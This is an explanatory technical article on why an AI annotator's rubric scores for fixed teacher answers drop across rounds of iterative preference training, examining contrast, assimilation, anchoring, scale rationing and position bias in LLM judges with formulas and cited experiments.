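# Why an AI annotator scores fixed teacher answers lower as the student model improves, and whether its preference labels stay valid

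## How an AI annotator labels training data in rounds

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, but that alone does not make it a good assistant. Developers therefore train it further on preferences. An annotator compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training makes answers like that one more probable. Human annotators are slow and must be paid, so researchers often use a second language model instead.

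The model being trained is the *student*, which technical papers also call the policy. The model that judges its answers is the *annotator*. Some methods add a *teacher*, a stronger model that writes one answer to every prompt, and these answers then stay fixed. A *preference pair* is two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred. The student learns from many such pairs.

As a student model improves, pairs built from its old answers soon become out of date. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, therefore trained the student in rounds. In each round, the student writes new answers, the annotator scores them alongside the teacher's, and the student trains on the resulting pairs. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt the procedure from the published description and ran it on two other students.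 In both studies, the average score of the teacher answers fell over the rounds although the answers themselves had not changed, and neither group could determine why. The possible causes depend on how the annotator produces its scores.

### Training on preference pairs

Both groups train the student with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which the paper *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. The older recipe has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that turns an answer into a number, to the marked pairs; then they use reinforcement learning to push the student towards answers with high numbers. DPO drops the reward model and adjusts the student directly, by searching for the student π that maximises

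$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y*⁺ the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one. The term π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student responds to *x* with exactly the answer *y*, and π_ref is the same probability under a frozen reference model. In this procedure the reference is a copy of the student from the start of the round, so each fraction measures how far training has since raised or lowered the probability of one answer. The number β sets how much a given shift counts. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, and 𝔼 takes the average over all pairs.

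Tsai and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start of a round, the student and reference are identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and σ gives 0.5. If training makes the preferred answer ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, then with this β the bracket is about 0.46 and σ gives about 0.61. The objective has risen because the student has moved in the intended direction.

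*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the formula in a few steps. Suppose every answer has a reward *r*, and the student should earn high rewards while staying close to the reference. The best possible student then gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Solving for *r* gives the reward in terms of the two probabilities and that constant. This result then goes into the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption that the chance of people preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The constant cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the formula above.

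It does not include how much better the annotator found *y*⁺, so a pair with scores of 6 and 1 enters in the same way as a pair with scores of 6 and 4. Tsai and colleagues note that every pair has equal weight at the first update of a round. The scores matter earlier, when they determine which pairs exist and which answer in each pair is *y*⁺.

### One round, step by step

Direct Nash Optimization refers to both a theoretical algorithm and a practical procedure that approximates it. The theoretical algorithm defines an answer's reward as its expected win rate against the student's own answers. The practical procedure uses an annotator's scores instead of that win rate. All the measurements relevant here come from the practical procedure.

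The prompts come from UltraFeedback, a public collection of roughly 64,000 user requests. Both groups split it into three non-overlapping parts, one for each round, and obtain a teacher answer to every prompt. At the start of a round, the student writes five answers to each prompt in that round's part, with enough randomness that the five differ. Tsai and colleagues drop answers with certain garbled character sequences before scoring, while Rosset and colleagues automatically mark highly repetitive answers as rejected.

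Next, the annotator receives a single query containing the prompt, a scoring guide and all six answers, five from the student and one from the teacher. It returns a score for each answer. In the 2026 study, the teacher's answer always comes last. If a reply is missing scores, which Tsai and colleagues observed, it is discarded and that prompt yields no pairs.

Two answers to the same prompt then form a preference pair if the preferred one scores at least five out of six and the rejected one scores lower, normally by at least two points. If the teacher answer scores 6 and the student's answers score 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2, the prompt yields five pairs, each with the teacher answer preferred. If no answer scores at least five, the prompt yields no pairs. A pair can also consist of two student answers, or of a student answer preferred over the teacher's.

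The student now trains on these pairs for a single pass. From the second round on, both groups mix in at most 30% of the previous round's pairs and 15% of those from the round before that, to keep earlier faults from returning. The annotator does not score these older answers again. The next round uses the improved student and the next part of the prompts. As a result, the annotator scores each teacher answer in only one round, and the average teacher scores of two rounds come from different sets of answers.

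Rosset and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, as both teacher and annotator, and the 7-billion-parameter Orca-2.5 as the student. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, for both roles in their main runs. Their students were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from Meta, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, from the French company Mistral. They also did runs with two open-weight models as annotators, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Mistral Large 2. Although their paper is dated 2026, they ran all their experiments between late July and December 2024, so neither study covers an annotator newer than that.

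### The rubric

The scoring guide is an additive rubric. An answer starts at zero and gains one point for each of six criteria, so scores run from 0 to 6. The criteria are the same in both studies:

| Point | What the answer must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Have the form of an answer, without endless repetition and without continuing the question or adding stray ones |
| 2 | Be relevant and give some information, even if incomplete or partly beside the point |
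| 3 | Deal with a substantial part of the question without rambling, though without fully resolving it |
| 4 | Answer nearly everything correctly and directly, with few errors and little padding |
| 5 | Be entirely correct and cover every aspect, in a well-organised, focused and succinct style |
| 6 | Be entirely correct and also concise, tailored to the question, free of unnecessary words and expert in content |

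"Additive" is a loose description of the criteria. If the third criterion is read literally, an answer that resolves the question completely does not earn that point. The list makes sense only if each criterion describes a better answer than the one before it, and an annotator has to guess that this is intended.

The rubric requires a succinct style for the fifth point and a stricter version of the same for the sixth. Only answers with five or six points can be the preferred answer in a pair, so under a strict reading of the rubric, a faultless but wordy answer should never be preferred. The annotators may not have been so strict, since in both studies the student's answers were longer at the end than at the start, yet their scores rose.

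The rubric is adapted from a five-point version that Yuan, Pang and colleagues used in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) to let a model judge its own answers. That version doesn't mention correctness, and it grants the fourth point even if an answer could be slightly more concise. Rosset and colleagues changed both of these and added the opening criterion about form. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), another study of training in rounds, reprints the older version as its judging prompt. The older version was a guide for scoring one answer at a time, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) prints it under the heading "Pointwise Judge Prompt", with room for one response.

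That origin still shows in the six-point version. Its first sentence refers to "the corresponding response", in the singular, and no criterion mentions any other answer. Whether an answer is correct, on topic or short does not depend on the answers shown with it. Both groups also end their prompts with an instruction to score each candidate separately. Read literally, the rubric is an absolute scale, so a fixed answer should keep its score whichever answers are shown with it.

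The instructions require absolute scores, but the annotator sees all six answers at once, and Rosset and colleagues intended it to compare them. They call it a best-effort model of general preferences because it "compares multiple candidate responses side-by-side in the context window". Neither paper resolves this conflict. One difference between the two prompts could also matter. Rosset and colleagues had the annotator write a justification of up to 100 words for each answer before scoring it, while Tsai and colleagues asked only for the scores.

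### Three ways to obtain a judgement

An annotator can score an answer alone, compare two answers, or score several side by side. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compare the first two methods in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Scoring answers alone may miss fine differences between them, and the researchers expect absolute scores to shift more than comparative verdicts when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison scales poorly, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates.

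An AI annotator can score six answers to a prompt side by side in one query. Scoring each answer alone takes six queries, and comparing every pair takes fifteen, or thirty if each pair appears in both orders. Over UltraFeedback, side-by-side scoring takes about 64,000 queries, compared with 384,000 for scoring each answer alone and 960,000 for comparing every pair once. Rosset and colleagues give efficiency as their reason for putting all candidates into one query. Even with this method, annotation cost about $34,000 per round in their largest experiment, which used 100,000 prompts in every round.

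Side-by-side scoring brings this saving but makes a drop in score harder to interpret. When an annotator scores each answer alone, the average for a fixed set of answers can change only through noise or a change in the annotator or its instructions. When it compares two answers, it gives a verdict instead of scores, and a fixed answer is expected to win less often as its opponents improve. Side-by-side scoring gives each answer a score, but the other answers may affect that score, as they would in a comparison. If a fixed answer's score drops, the reader can't tell from the score alone whether the annotator now judges that answer to be worse or the answers beside it to be better.

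### Reliability and validity

Labels can be judged on their reliability and their validity. A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it reflects the quantity it is meant to measure. For example, a fairground attendant measures children with a tape whose first two centimetres have broken off. A child who is 119 centimetres tall measures 121 centimetres each time, so the tape is reliable but not valid as a measure of height. It still shows correctly which of two children is taller, but the attendant wrongly lets this child on a ride with a minimum height of 120 centimetres.

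Preference labels depend on both the order and the level of the annotator's scores. The annotator only needs to get the order right to decide which of two answers is better, but an answer must also pass a threshold of five points to count as preferred. An annotator could therefore rank all six answers correctly and still let the wrong ones pass the threshold.

Repeating a query tests only reliability. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, and it gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, or 77.5% when the prompt included three worked examples. They did not make the prompt with examples their default, in part because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy". Testing validity requires an outside standard. They used human judgement, and GPT-4 agreed with it more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

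That is good evidence for GPT-4's judgements on the kinds of questions they tested. It is weaker evidence about the training rounds, where the annotator gives six scores at once and the student has trained on that annotator's earlier preferences. Tsai and colleagues report no comparison with human preferences, so the validity of their labels remains unmeasured.

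## Judge calibration: scores that depend on the other answers shown

As the student improves, the annotator sees the teacher answers beside better student answers. If the other answers shown affect a score, the teacher's average could fall even when the annotator, rubric and prompt difficulty stay the same.

Here, an annotator is *calibrated* if a score stands for the same quality whatever else is in the query. An answer that gets 5 beside poor answers then also gets 5 beside excellent ones. Calibration can fail in two directions. In a *contrast effect*, an answer's score falls when the other answers are better. In an *assimilation effect*, the score moves towards the level of the other answers, so it rises when they are better. Of the two, only a contrast effect could make the teacher's scores fall as the student improves.

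### A formula for the effect of neighbours

The simplest model has a single coefficient:

$$s_i = q_i - c\,(m_i - r)$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of an answer, *q*ᵢ is its quality in rubric points, and *m*ᵢ is the average quality of the other five answers. The reference level *r* is the quality at which the other answers have no effect on the score. The coefficient *c* is positive for a contrast effect, negative for an assimilation effect and zero for a calibrated annotator. Scores are whole numbers, so the formula can only describe averages over many queries.

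Suppose *r* is 4, *c* is 0.25 and the teacher answer has a quality of 5. The teacher answer scores 5.25 on average when the student answers beside it have an average quality of 3, and 4.75 when they have an average quality of 5. A two-point improvement in the student therefore lowers the teacher answer's average score by half a point.

At *c* = 1, the six scores in a query always add up to 6*r*, so one answer's score can rise only if the others fall by the same total. The scores then no longer show whether the set as a whole is good or bad. When *c* is between 0 and 1, the scores mix absolute and relative judgement.

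The formula does not change the order of the answers. Any two answers in a query are compared with the same four others and with each other, so the gap between their scores equals the gap in their quality multiplied by 1 + *c*/5. For *c* = 0.25, that is an increase of 5%. A contrast effect of this kind would shift the overall level of the scores but barely change the differences between them.

### Fitting the formula to the scores

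The two groups' results contain four series of average teacher and student scores over three rounds. Series A comes from the main run by Rosset and colleagues, and series B from a restricted variant in which the student trains only on pairs that favour the teacher answer. Series C and D come from the runs by Tsai and colleagues with the Llama and Mistral students. In series A, the teacher's average fell from 4.99 to 4.62 and then to 4.59, while the student's rose from 3.46 to 4.61 and then to 5.25. For the teacher answers, *q* and *r* are constant, so their average score should change by −*c* times the change in the student's average quality. If the student's gain in score equals its gain in quality, *c* is the fall in the teacher's score divided by the student's gain. Between the first and second rounds, this gives 0.32, 0.16, 0.38 and 0.89.

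All four values are positive, as a contrast effect requires, but the largest is more than five times the smallest. If the formula is right, all four are also too high, because student scores depend on context too. Each student answer appears beside four other student answers and the teacher answer. When the student's quality rises by one point, the average quality of those five answers rises by 0.8 points, so the student's score rises by only 1 − 0.8*c*. Correcting for this lowers the coefficients to about 0.25, 0.14, 0.29 and 0.52. In the last series, the student's true improvement would be about 1.7 times as large as its scores suggest.

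A free coefficient can match any single change, so none of this tests the formula. The second step does test it, because if *c* is constant within a series, the ratio of the drop in the teacher's score to the student's gain should be constant too.

| Series | Teacher's fall ÷ student's gain, first step | Student's gain, second step | Predicted change in teacher score | Actual change in teacher score |
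|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.64 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.09 | −0.03 | −0.16 |
| D | 0.89 | 0.20 | −0.18 | +0.03 |

The formula fails in all four series. In series A, the student made the largest gain of the second step, but the teacher's score hardly changed. In B and D, the teacher's score rose. In C, the student barely improved, yet the teacher's score fell almost five times as much as predicted. Across the four series combined, the students gained 1.28 points in this step and the teachers lost 0.06, a ratio of about 0.05.

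Another comparison also counts against a contrast effect, which would lower the teacher's scores when the student's answers are better. In the second round, the student in the restricted variant (series B) had a higher average score than the student trained with the full procedure (series A), and the teacher answers shown beside its answers also scored higher. If both runs used the same part of the prompts, a change in prompts between rounds cannot explain this difference, because both runs are compared in the same round.

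A constant, linear contrast effect therefore explains the whole pattern poorly, but contrast may still have caused the first fall. The effect may be large at first and then level off. The prompts in a later round may also have been easier or harder for the teacher, which would hide the effect or add to it.

### Rationing of top marks

The scale is one reason for such levelling off. The annotator gives whole numbers from 0 to 6, so a single answer can't lose a fraction of a point. The first fall in series A, from 4.99 to 4.62, is a net loss of 37 points per 100 prompts. Out of 100 answers, 37 could have dropped by one point, 50 could have dropped by one point while 13 rose by one, or 18 could have dropped by two points and one by a single point. These cases would have different causes but the same average.

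An annotator trying to separate six good answers on this scale has few scores to use, so it may give a 6 only to the best answer in the query, even if two or three would get a 6 if scored alone. Neither group's prompt limits the number of top scores, so this would be the annotator's own tendency, and it would violate the instruction to score each answer separately.

Rationing makes the teacher's score depend on the best student answer instead of the average one. Suppose each of the five student answers independently has a 2% chance of beating the teacher's. At least one then beats it on about 10% of prompts. If the chance per answer rises to 10%, that share rises to 41%, and the teacher loses its top mark on another 31 of every 100 prompts. A later rise of the same size, from 30% to 38% per answer, takes away the top mark on only 8 more. Five answers from one model are not independent, so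 the real changes would be smaller, but early improvements in the student would still lower the teacher's score more than later ones.

This fits series A, where the score fell sharply, then barely changed in the next step. It doesn't fit series C, and it doesn't explain why the teacher's score rises again in B and D. The share of queries in which two or more answers received a 6 would show directly whether the annotator rations 6s, which an average score cannot show.

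The annotator may also use the scale unevenly. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had small open models rate the coherence of news summaries on five-point scales with different end points. On a scale from 2 to 6, two Llama models leaned heavily towards 4, while two Qwen models leaned towards 2. If an annotator leans towards one score, a slight change in the other answers shown may have no effect on an answer at that score but a large effect on one just above it, and a single coefficient would not capture this difference.

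### How people rate things in a set

*Category Judgment* (Parducci, 1965) presents range-frequency theory, the classic account of this problem in human ratings. In this theory, when people sort items into categories such as "small" and "large", their rating of each item is a weighted average of its place in the range and its rank. Its place in the range is how far it lies from the lowest item towards the highest, and its rank is the share of the other items that it exceeds.

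The theory makes a sharper prediction about the six answers than the linear formula does. Suppose the student answers have qualities of 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, and the teacher answer has a quality of 5. The teacher answer is at the top of the range and exceeds all five others, so it gets the highest rating. That rating stays the same if the student answers improve but all remain below 5. If they improve to 3, 4, 4.5, 5.5 and 6, the teacher answer is two thirds of the way up the range and exceeds three of the five others. With equal weights on these two fractions, its rating is 0.63 of the maximum, or 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 6.

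Under range-frequency theory, a teacher answer loses points only where a student answer has overtaken it, whereas under the linear formula it loses points even on prompts where it is still the best. The two groups could distinguish between these using the scores they already have, by checking whether the teacher answer's score fell on prompts where it still came first. Neither prediction would hold exactly, because the annotator's rubric also sets a range by describing what a 0 and a 6 look like.

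In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee studied how people's valuations change when they see two options together instead of one at a time. In one example, one dictionary has 10,000 entries and looks new, and the other has 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered more money for the intact dictionary, but people who saw both offered more for the torn one. He argues that a torn cover is easy to judge alone, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, so they ignore the number until they have another to compare it with.

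This matters for the teacher answers because some of the rubric's criteria resemble the number of entries. The fifth point requires an answer to cover every aspect of the question, and an annotator may not notice that an answer leaves out an important exception until another answer mentions it. If better student answers expose gaps in the teacher's answers, the teacher's score will fall, and the lower score will be more accurate because the first-round score was too generous. The annotator is still uncalibrated by the definition above, since it gives the same answer different scores depending on the other answers shown.

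### Generous marks for answers scored alone

There is good evidence that AI judges are generous when they have nothing to compare an answer with. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time, on a scale from 1 to 10. The preferred answers often averaged above 8, but several judges gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. The researchers' explanation is that most answers seem strong in isolation.

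This compression produces many ties. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two answers in 42.5%. InternLM2.5 20B tied them in 69%. Moving to a ten-point scale reduced the Llama model's ties to about 27%. When the researchers repeated the same query, even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time.

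A teacher answer among five weak student answers is in a somewhat similar position, because little in the query shows what it lacks. As the student improves, the annotator has better answers to compare it with. If this explanation is right, the teacher's scores should fall most when the student first becomes competent and change less after that. This is a conjecture, because Girrbach and colleagues did not score the same answers side by side to see how far the marks would drop. In series A, the teacher's average in the first round was also 4.99, a full point below the maximum, so the annotator was already finding fault with many of the answers.

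### Items that share a query

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) is the most direct test of whether an AI judge treats items in one query separately. Five open-weight models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters each, judged 2,000 items per task in batches of 25. The tasks were spotting harmful comments, grading school pupils' short answers and giving star ratings to reviews. The researchers then shuffled the items into new random batches and counted how many pass-or-fail decisions changed.

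For harmful comments and short answers, 11–22% of decisions changed when the batch changed. Some would have changed anyway, because any small change to a prompt can tip a close decision. For comparison, the researchers reworded the instructions or renamed the items' labels. New batches changed 6.5–13.3 percentage points more decisions than either of these edits. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their decisions. For star ratings, an easy task for these models, the figure was only 2.9–3.9%.

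The models told good items from bad about as well in batches as they did one item at a time, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed a problem. But batching did more than add random error. Xie and Alanwar took the majority verdict over 15 random batches, which should cancel out most of the random variation between batches, and it still differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8.4–17.8% of cases.

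Most of the variation between batches came from the order of the items and each item's own place in the query. Which other items were present accounted for 11–22% of it. This part is the most relevant to the teacher's scores, because the student's progress changes the answers shown alongside the teacher's but not the number of answers. Small shifts in an underlying score can flip many decisions if answers lie close to a threshold. In the researchers' statistical model, with a threshold in the middle of the distribution, a change that contributes 1% of the variance in scores flips 4.5% of decisions, and one that contributes 10% flips 14.4%.

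The other items in a batch can influence a verdict through their texts and through the verdicts the model has already given them. A language model writes its output from left to right, so when it reaches the twelfth verdict in a batch of 25, it has read all 25 items and written 11 verdicts. Xie and Alanwar separated the two influences by editing single outputs midway. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing the texts of the other items changed 9–26%. An annotator that scores six answers in one reply can be influenced in both ways.

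The experiment shows that an item's score depends on the other items in its batch. It can't show that better items in the batch lower the score, because the batches were random and none was consistently better than another. The items were also unrelated, whereas the student and teacher give competing answers to the same prompt, which could well make the effect stronger. On the other hand, the annotators in the training studies were mostly larger models than those tested here.

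In an earlier experiment, which Xie and Alanwar cite, Chen and colleagues (2024) placed relevant or irrelevant documents before a fixed target document and asked a language model how relevant the target was. They found contrast effects, with the target scoring lower after relevant documents than after irrelevant ones. An effect in the same direction could explain the teacher's falling scores, though relevance to a search is a much simpler quality than the rubric's six criteria.

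### The same answer with and without its peers

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, also controlled the quality of the other statements shown with an answer. Six judge models rated the answer's truthfulness on a five-point scale, once on its own and once after reading short statements on the question by six named people. These statements were all correct, all wrong, or half correct and half wrong. Because the answer stayed the same, any change in its rating came from the judge.

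The judges moved in opposite directions. The researchers summarised each one with a number that is positive if correct peers raise the rating and wrong peers lower it, and negative in the reverse case. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the results were:

| Judge | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.637 | +0.607 to +0.668 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.008 | −0.037 to +0.022 |
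| GPT-4o | −0.096 | −0.163 to −0.030 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.172 | −0.230 to −0.114 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.237 | −0.304 to −0.169 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.327 | −0.359 to −0.295 |

These numbers are positions on a statistical scale, not rating points. The researchers estimated the two OpenAI models separately, so those models' numbers are not strictly comparable with the rest. GPT-4o is especially relevant because Tsai and colleagues used it as their annotator. Its shift is in the direction of a contrast effect, but small. If GPT-4o has a 50% chance of rating an answer above some level when all six peers are wrong, that chance is about 45% under the statistical model when all six are right.

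A negative shift can also come from an effect closer to assimilation than to contrast. The tested answers came from models that had read the peers' statements, and some had adopted the peers' mistakes. A judge that favors majority views would rate a wrong answer higher when six people appear to agree with it, which also counts as a negative shift. The statistical model does not account for whether the answer agrees with the peers, so it cannot separate this effect from contrast.

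In this experiment the judge scores only one answer and treats the peers' statements, each about a line long, as background. Side-by-side scoring requires a score for every answer, which encourages the judge to compare them much more strongly. The finding that carries over to side-by-side scoring is that the direction of the effect depends on the judge. There is therefore no reason to expect the same coefficient from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and an open-weight annotator, which makes the spread of values in the first step less surprising.

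### Scores already in view

An annotator that scores six answers in one reply has its earlier scores in context when it writes the later ones. Research on people suggests that seeing a number pulls later estimates toward it. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The group that saw 10 estimated 25%, and the group that saw 65 estimated 45%. Psychologists call this effect *anchoring*, a form of assimilation.

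*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge models for this bias. The judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, either alone or with a note that described the text as a revision and gave the attempt number and a previous score. The previous score was random and always below 4, the passing score. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with the note. GPT-4.1's scores fell by an average of 0.41 points and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's by 0.71, while Llama 3.1 8B's stayed about the same. An explicit warning to disregard the note did not reduce the effect, but the researchers tried this with only one judge on one task.

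The design does not establish that the low number itself pulled the scores down, because all the previous scores were low and the note also implied that the text had already failed at least once. The probabilities behind the scores, most clearly for GPT-4.1, changed markedly when the note was present, but little with the exact number in it. If the judge were anchoring on the number, a 1 should have lowered its scores more than a 3. The setting also differs from side-by-side scoring because the previous score belonged to the text under review, so the judge might have treated it as evidence of that text's quality, which a neighbouring answer's score is not.

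*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tests how earlier verdicts on other items affect a model's judgement. Eleven models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. Temkit concludes that the models shift slightly towards the prevailing answer, and that the shift is about the same after five turns as after fifty. Relative to its spread, the shift was roughly twice as large for items on which the model wavered without any history.

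The reported numbers do not support the stated direction. Temkit defines the shift after mostly negative histories as the change in the probability of "no", and the average is −0.107, so "no" became less likely. After mostly positive histories, "yes" became more likely by 0.049, and after balanced histories, "no" became less likely by 0.097. Taken literally, every kind of history made the models more favourable. A separate test on GPT-4.1 Nano is consistent with this reading, since the probability of "yes" rose after both positive and negative histories. The study is decent evidence that previous verdicts influence later ones, but weak evidence for assimilation. It also used separate conversation turns and two possible verdicts, whereas the annotator writes six scores from 0 to 6 at once.

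### Scored examples as a reference

Some developers add a scored example to try to keep the judge's scale steady. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) showed five judges a reference answer labelled with the top score of 5 before they scored another answer to the same question. Between 35% and 49% of the scores changed. For GPT-4o, about 46% changed on each of the two datasets, with an average change of 0.56 points on one and 0.72 on the other. Changing the order of the rubric or its numbering style altered only 16–25% of GPT-4o's scores on the same data.

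Including a reference answer in the query resembles side-by-side scoring because the judge sees a strong answer to the same question, but here the judge is told that the reference is excellent and doesn't have to score it. The resulting score changes don't measure bias alone, because they include cases where the reference helped the judge score more accurately. Guerra and colleagues found that including the correct answer helped four open-weight judges separate right answers from wrong ones. The average score for known correct answers rose from 3.91 to 4.90 out of 5, and the average for known wrong answers fell from 2.32 to 1.60.

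Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested whether showing the judge an example from another question improved its scoring. GPT-5.4 scored four answers to each of about 1,750 questions, one at a time. It gave the best answer the highest score for 71.7% of questions without an example and for 72.4–73.8% with one, a difference within or close to the margin of error. When the researchers averaged eight scores per answer, the example made no real difference.

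The test behind that result could not have detected a shift in the judge's scale, because the queries for all four answers to a question contained the same example. If a poor example raised every score by half a point, the order of the four answers would stay the same, and so would the accuracy. The concern here is the level of the scores, which accuracy in choosing the best answer does not measure.

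### Contrast and assimilation at once

None of these experiments has a judge score each answer to a prompt while one answer stays fixed and the others change from weaker to stronger. Together, they make it likely that the annotator's scores depend on the other answers shown, but they don't establish how large the effect is, or even whether stronger alternatives raise or lower the fixed answer's score.

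The two effects may also work against each other. In the prompt that Tsai and colleagues used, the teacher answer comes last. If the annotator scores the answers in order, it writes five student scores before the teacher's. Better student answers could then lower the teacher's score by contrast, while the higher scores just written raise it by assimilation. The observed change would be the difference between the two effects. The teacher's score could fall in one round and rise in the next, as it did in series B and D, only because their relative strength had changed.

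An explanation with two opposing effects can fit any series of scores, so it needs independent evidence. Xie and Alanwar's editing technique could provide it. A researcher could keep the six answers the same and change only the five student scores that precede the teacher's, then keep those scores the same and change only the student answers. If raising the student scores raises the teacher's score, and improving the student answers lowers it, both effects are present, and their sizes can be compared with the teacher's first fall in series A, which was 0.37 points.

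## Position, length and resemblance to the annotator

An annotator can favour an answer because of where it stands in the query, because of its length, or because it reads like the annotator's own writing. Such a bias doesn't by itself explain a falling score. If GPT-4o took 0.3 points off the last answer in every query, a teacher answer that deserved 4.9 would get 4.6 in the first round and 4.6 in the third. More generally, let the teacher's average score in round *t* be

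$$\bar{s}_t = \bar{q} + b_t$$

where *q̄* is the average quality of the teacher answers and *b*ₜ is the average effect of the bias in that round. If the teacher answers are equally good in both rounds, the score changes by *b*ₜ₊₁ − *b*ₜ, which is zero for any constant bias, however large.

A bias can cause drift only if it depends on something that training changes. Position bias may matter more once the student's answers are close to the teacher's in quality. Length bias may matter more once the student writes longer answers than the teacher, and a preference for familiar text could help the student once it has learned to write text the annotator finds familiar.

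### The teacher answer's place in the query

In the 2026 study, the teacher answer always comes last, so any position bias affects it every time, as Tsai and colleagues note. The order in the 2024 study is uncertain. Rosset and colleagues print a prompt with a single placeholder for all the candidates, and note in the caption only that one of them comes from GPT-4. Their algorithm lists the teacher answer after the student answers, but in an unordered set. If they shuffled the candidates, position bias would average out and could not explain why the teacher's score fell from 4.99 to 4.59 in their main run.

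According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), the position that an AI judge favours in pairwise comparison differs between models. Most of the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested favoured the first answer, and *JudgeLM* (2023) reports the same for a model fine-tuned to judge. Position bias can also differ between questions. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats several political-science studies with AI judgements, one model favoured the second of two statements by 3.6 percentage points in one study and showed almost no lean (0.3 points) in another. Reversing the order changed its verdict about equally often in both studies (8.8% and 8.5% of pairs).

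In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared closely matched answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. GPT-4o-mini usually chose answer A on 21 questions (72%), which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first position. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 (59%), which could easily be chance.

The interpretation is doubtful, because Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers on every trial, and GPT-4o-mini still gave the same verdict in at least 96% of trials on at least half of the questions. If "A" means a particular answer, the judge was choosing that answer wherever it appeared, and the 72% does not measure a preference for position. "A" could instead mean the first slot, but then the judge was choosing a slot almost regardless of the text, which is hard to believe of a model that judges tolerably well elsewhere.

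Larger judges seem less sensitive to order. In *LCES* (2025), a study of essay grading, swapping the order of two essays changed Mistral 7B's verdict for 51.4% of pairs on one dataset, and GPT-4o was more consistent than the smaller judges. Correcting for order raised GPT-4o's agreement with the reference grades only from 0.649 to 0.653, where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that order bias is modest in GPT-4o, the model Tsai and colleagues used, at least when the query contains two essays.

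None of these results shows whether GPT-4o raises or lowers the score of the last of six answers because of its position, but Tsai and colleagues' stored scores could give a good indication. The five student answers to a prompt are random draws from the same model, so on average they are equally good. If the fifth scores lower than the first on average over the roughly 21,000 prompts of a round, the annotator must be scoring answers differently by position. With that many prompts, even a difference of 0.1 points would be clear. The researchers could compare this trend across rounds without new queries, but they would still have to assume that it extends to the sixth position.

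### Position bias and closeness in quality

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 judge models on two benchmarks to study when position matters most. On MT-Bench, each judge compared answers from 30 models with those of a fixed baseline model on 80 questions. On DevBench, it compared answers from ten models with human answers on 112 questions. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so it gave 4,800 verdicts on MT-Bench and 2,240 on DevBench.

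The researchers also repeated a sample of queries three times and found that random variation did not explain the position bias of capable judges. A single judge's favoured position varied greatly between tasks. The quality gap between two answers strongly affected whether the judge chose the same winner in both orders, while the length of the texts had little effect.

Part of the link with quality follows from how Shi and colleagues measure the gap. They count a pair as a win if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and as half a win for each side if the verdict changes or the judge declares a tie. The gap is the distance between a model's resulting win rate and 50%. For *n* pairs, with *W*ₐ consistent wins for one model and *W*_b for the other, this simplifies to

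$$\text{gap} = \frac{|W_a - W_b|}{2n}$$

Suppose one model consistently wins 70 of 100 pairs, the other wins 10, and the verdict changes on 20. The gap is then 0.30. If the verdict changes on 60 pairs instead, the gap can't exceed 0.20, however much better one model really is. An inconsistent judge therefore produces small gaps. A gap computed from human ratings of the answers would not depend on the judge's consistency.

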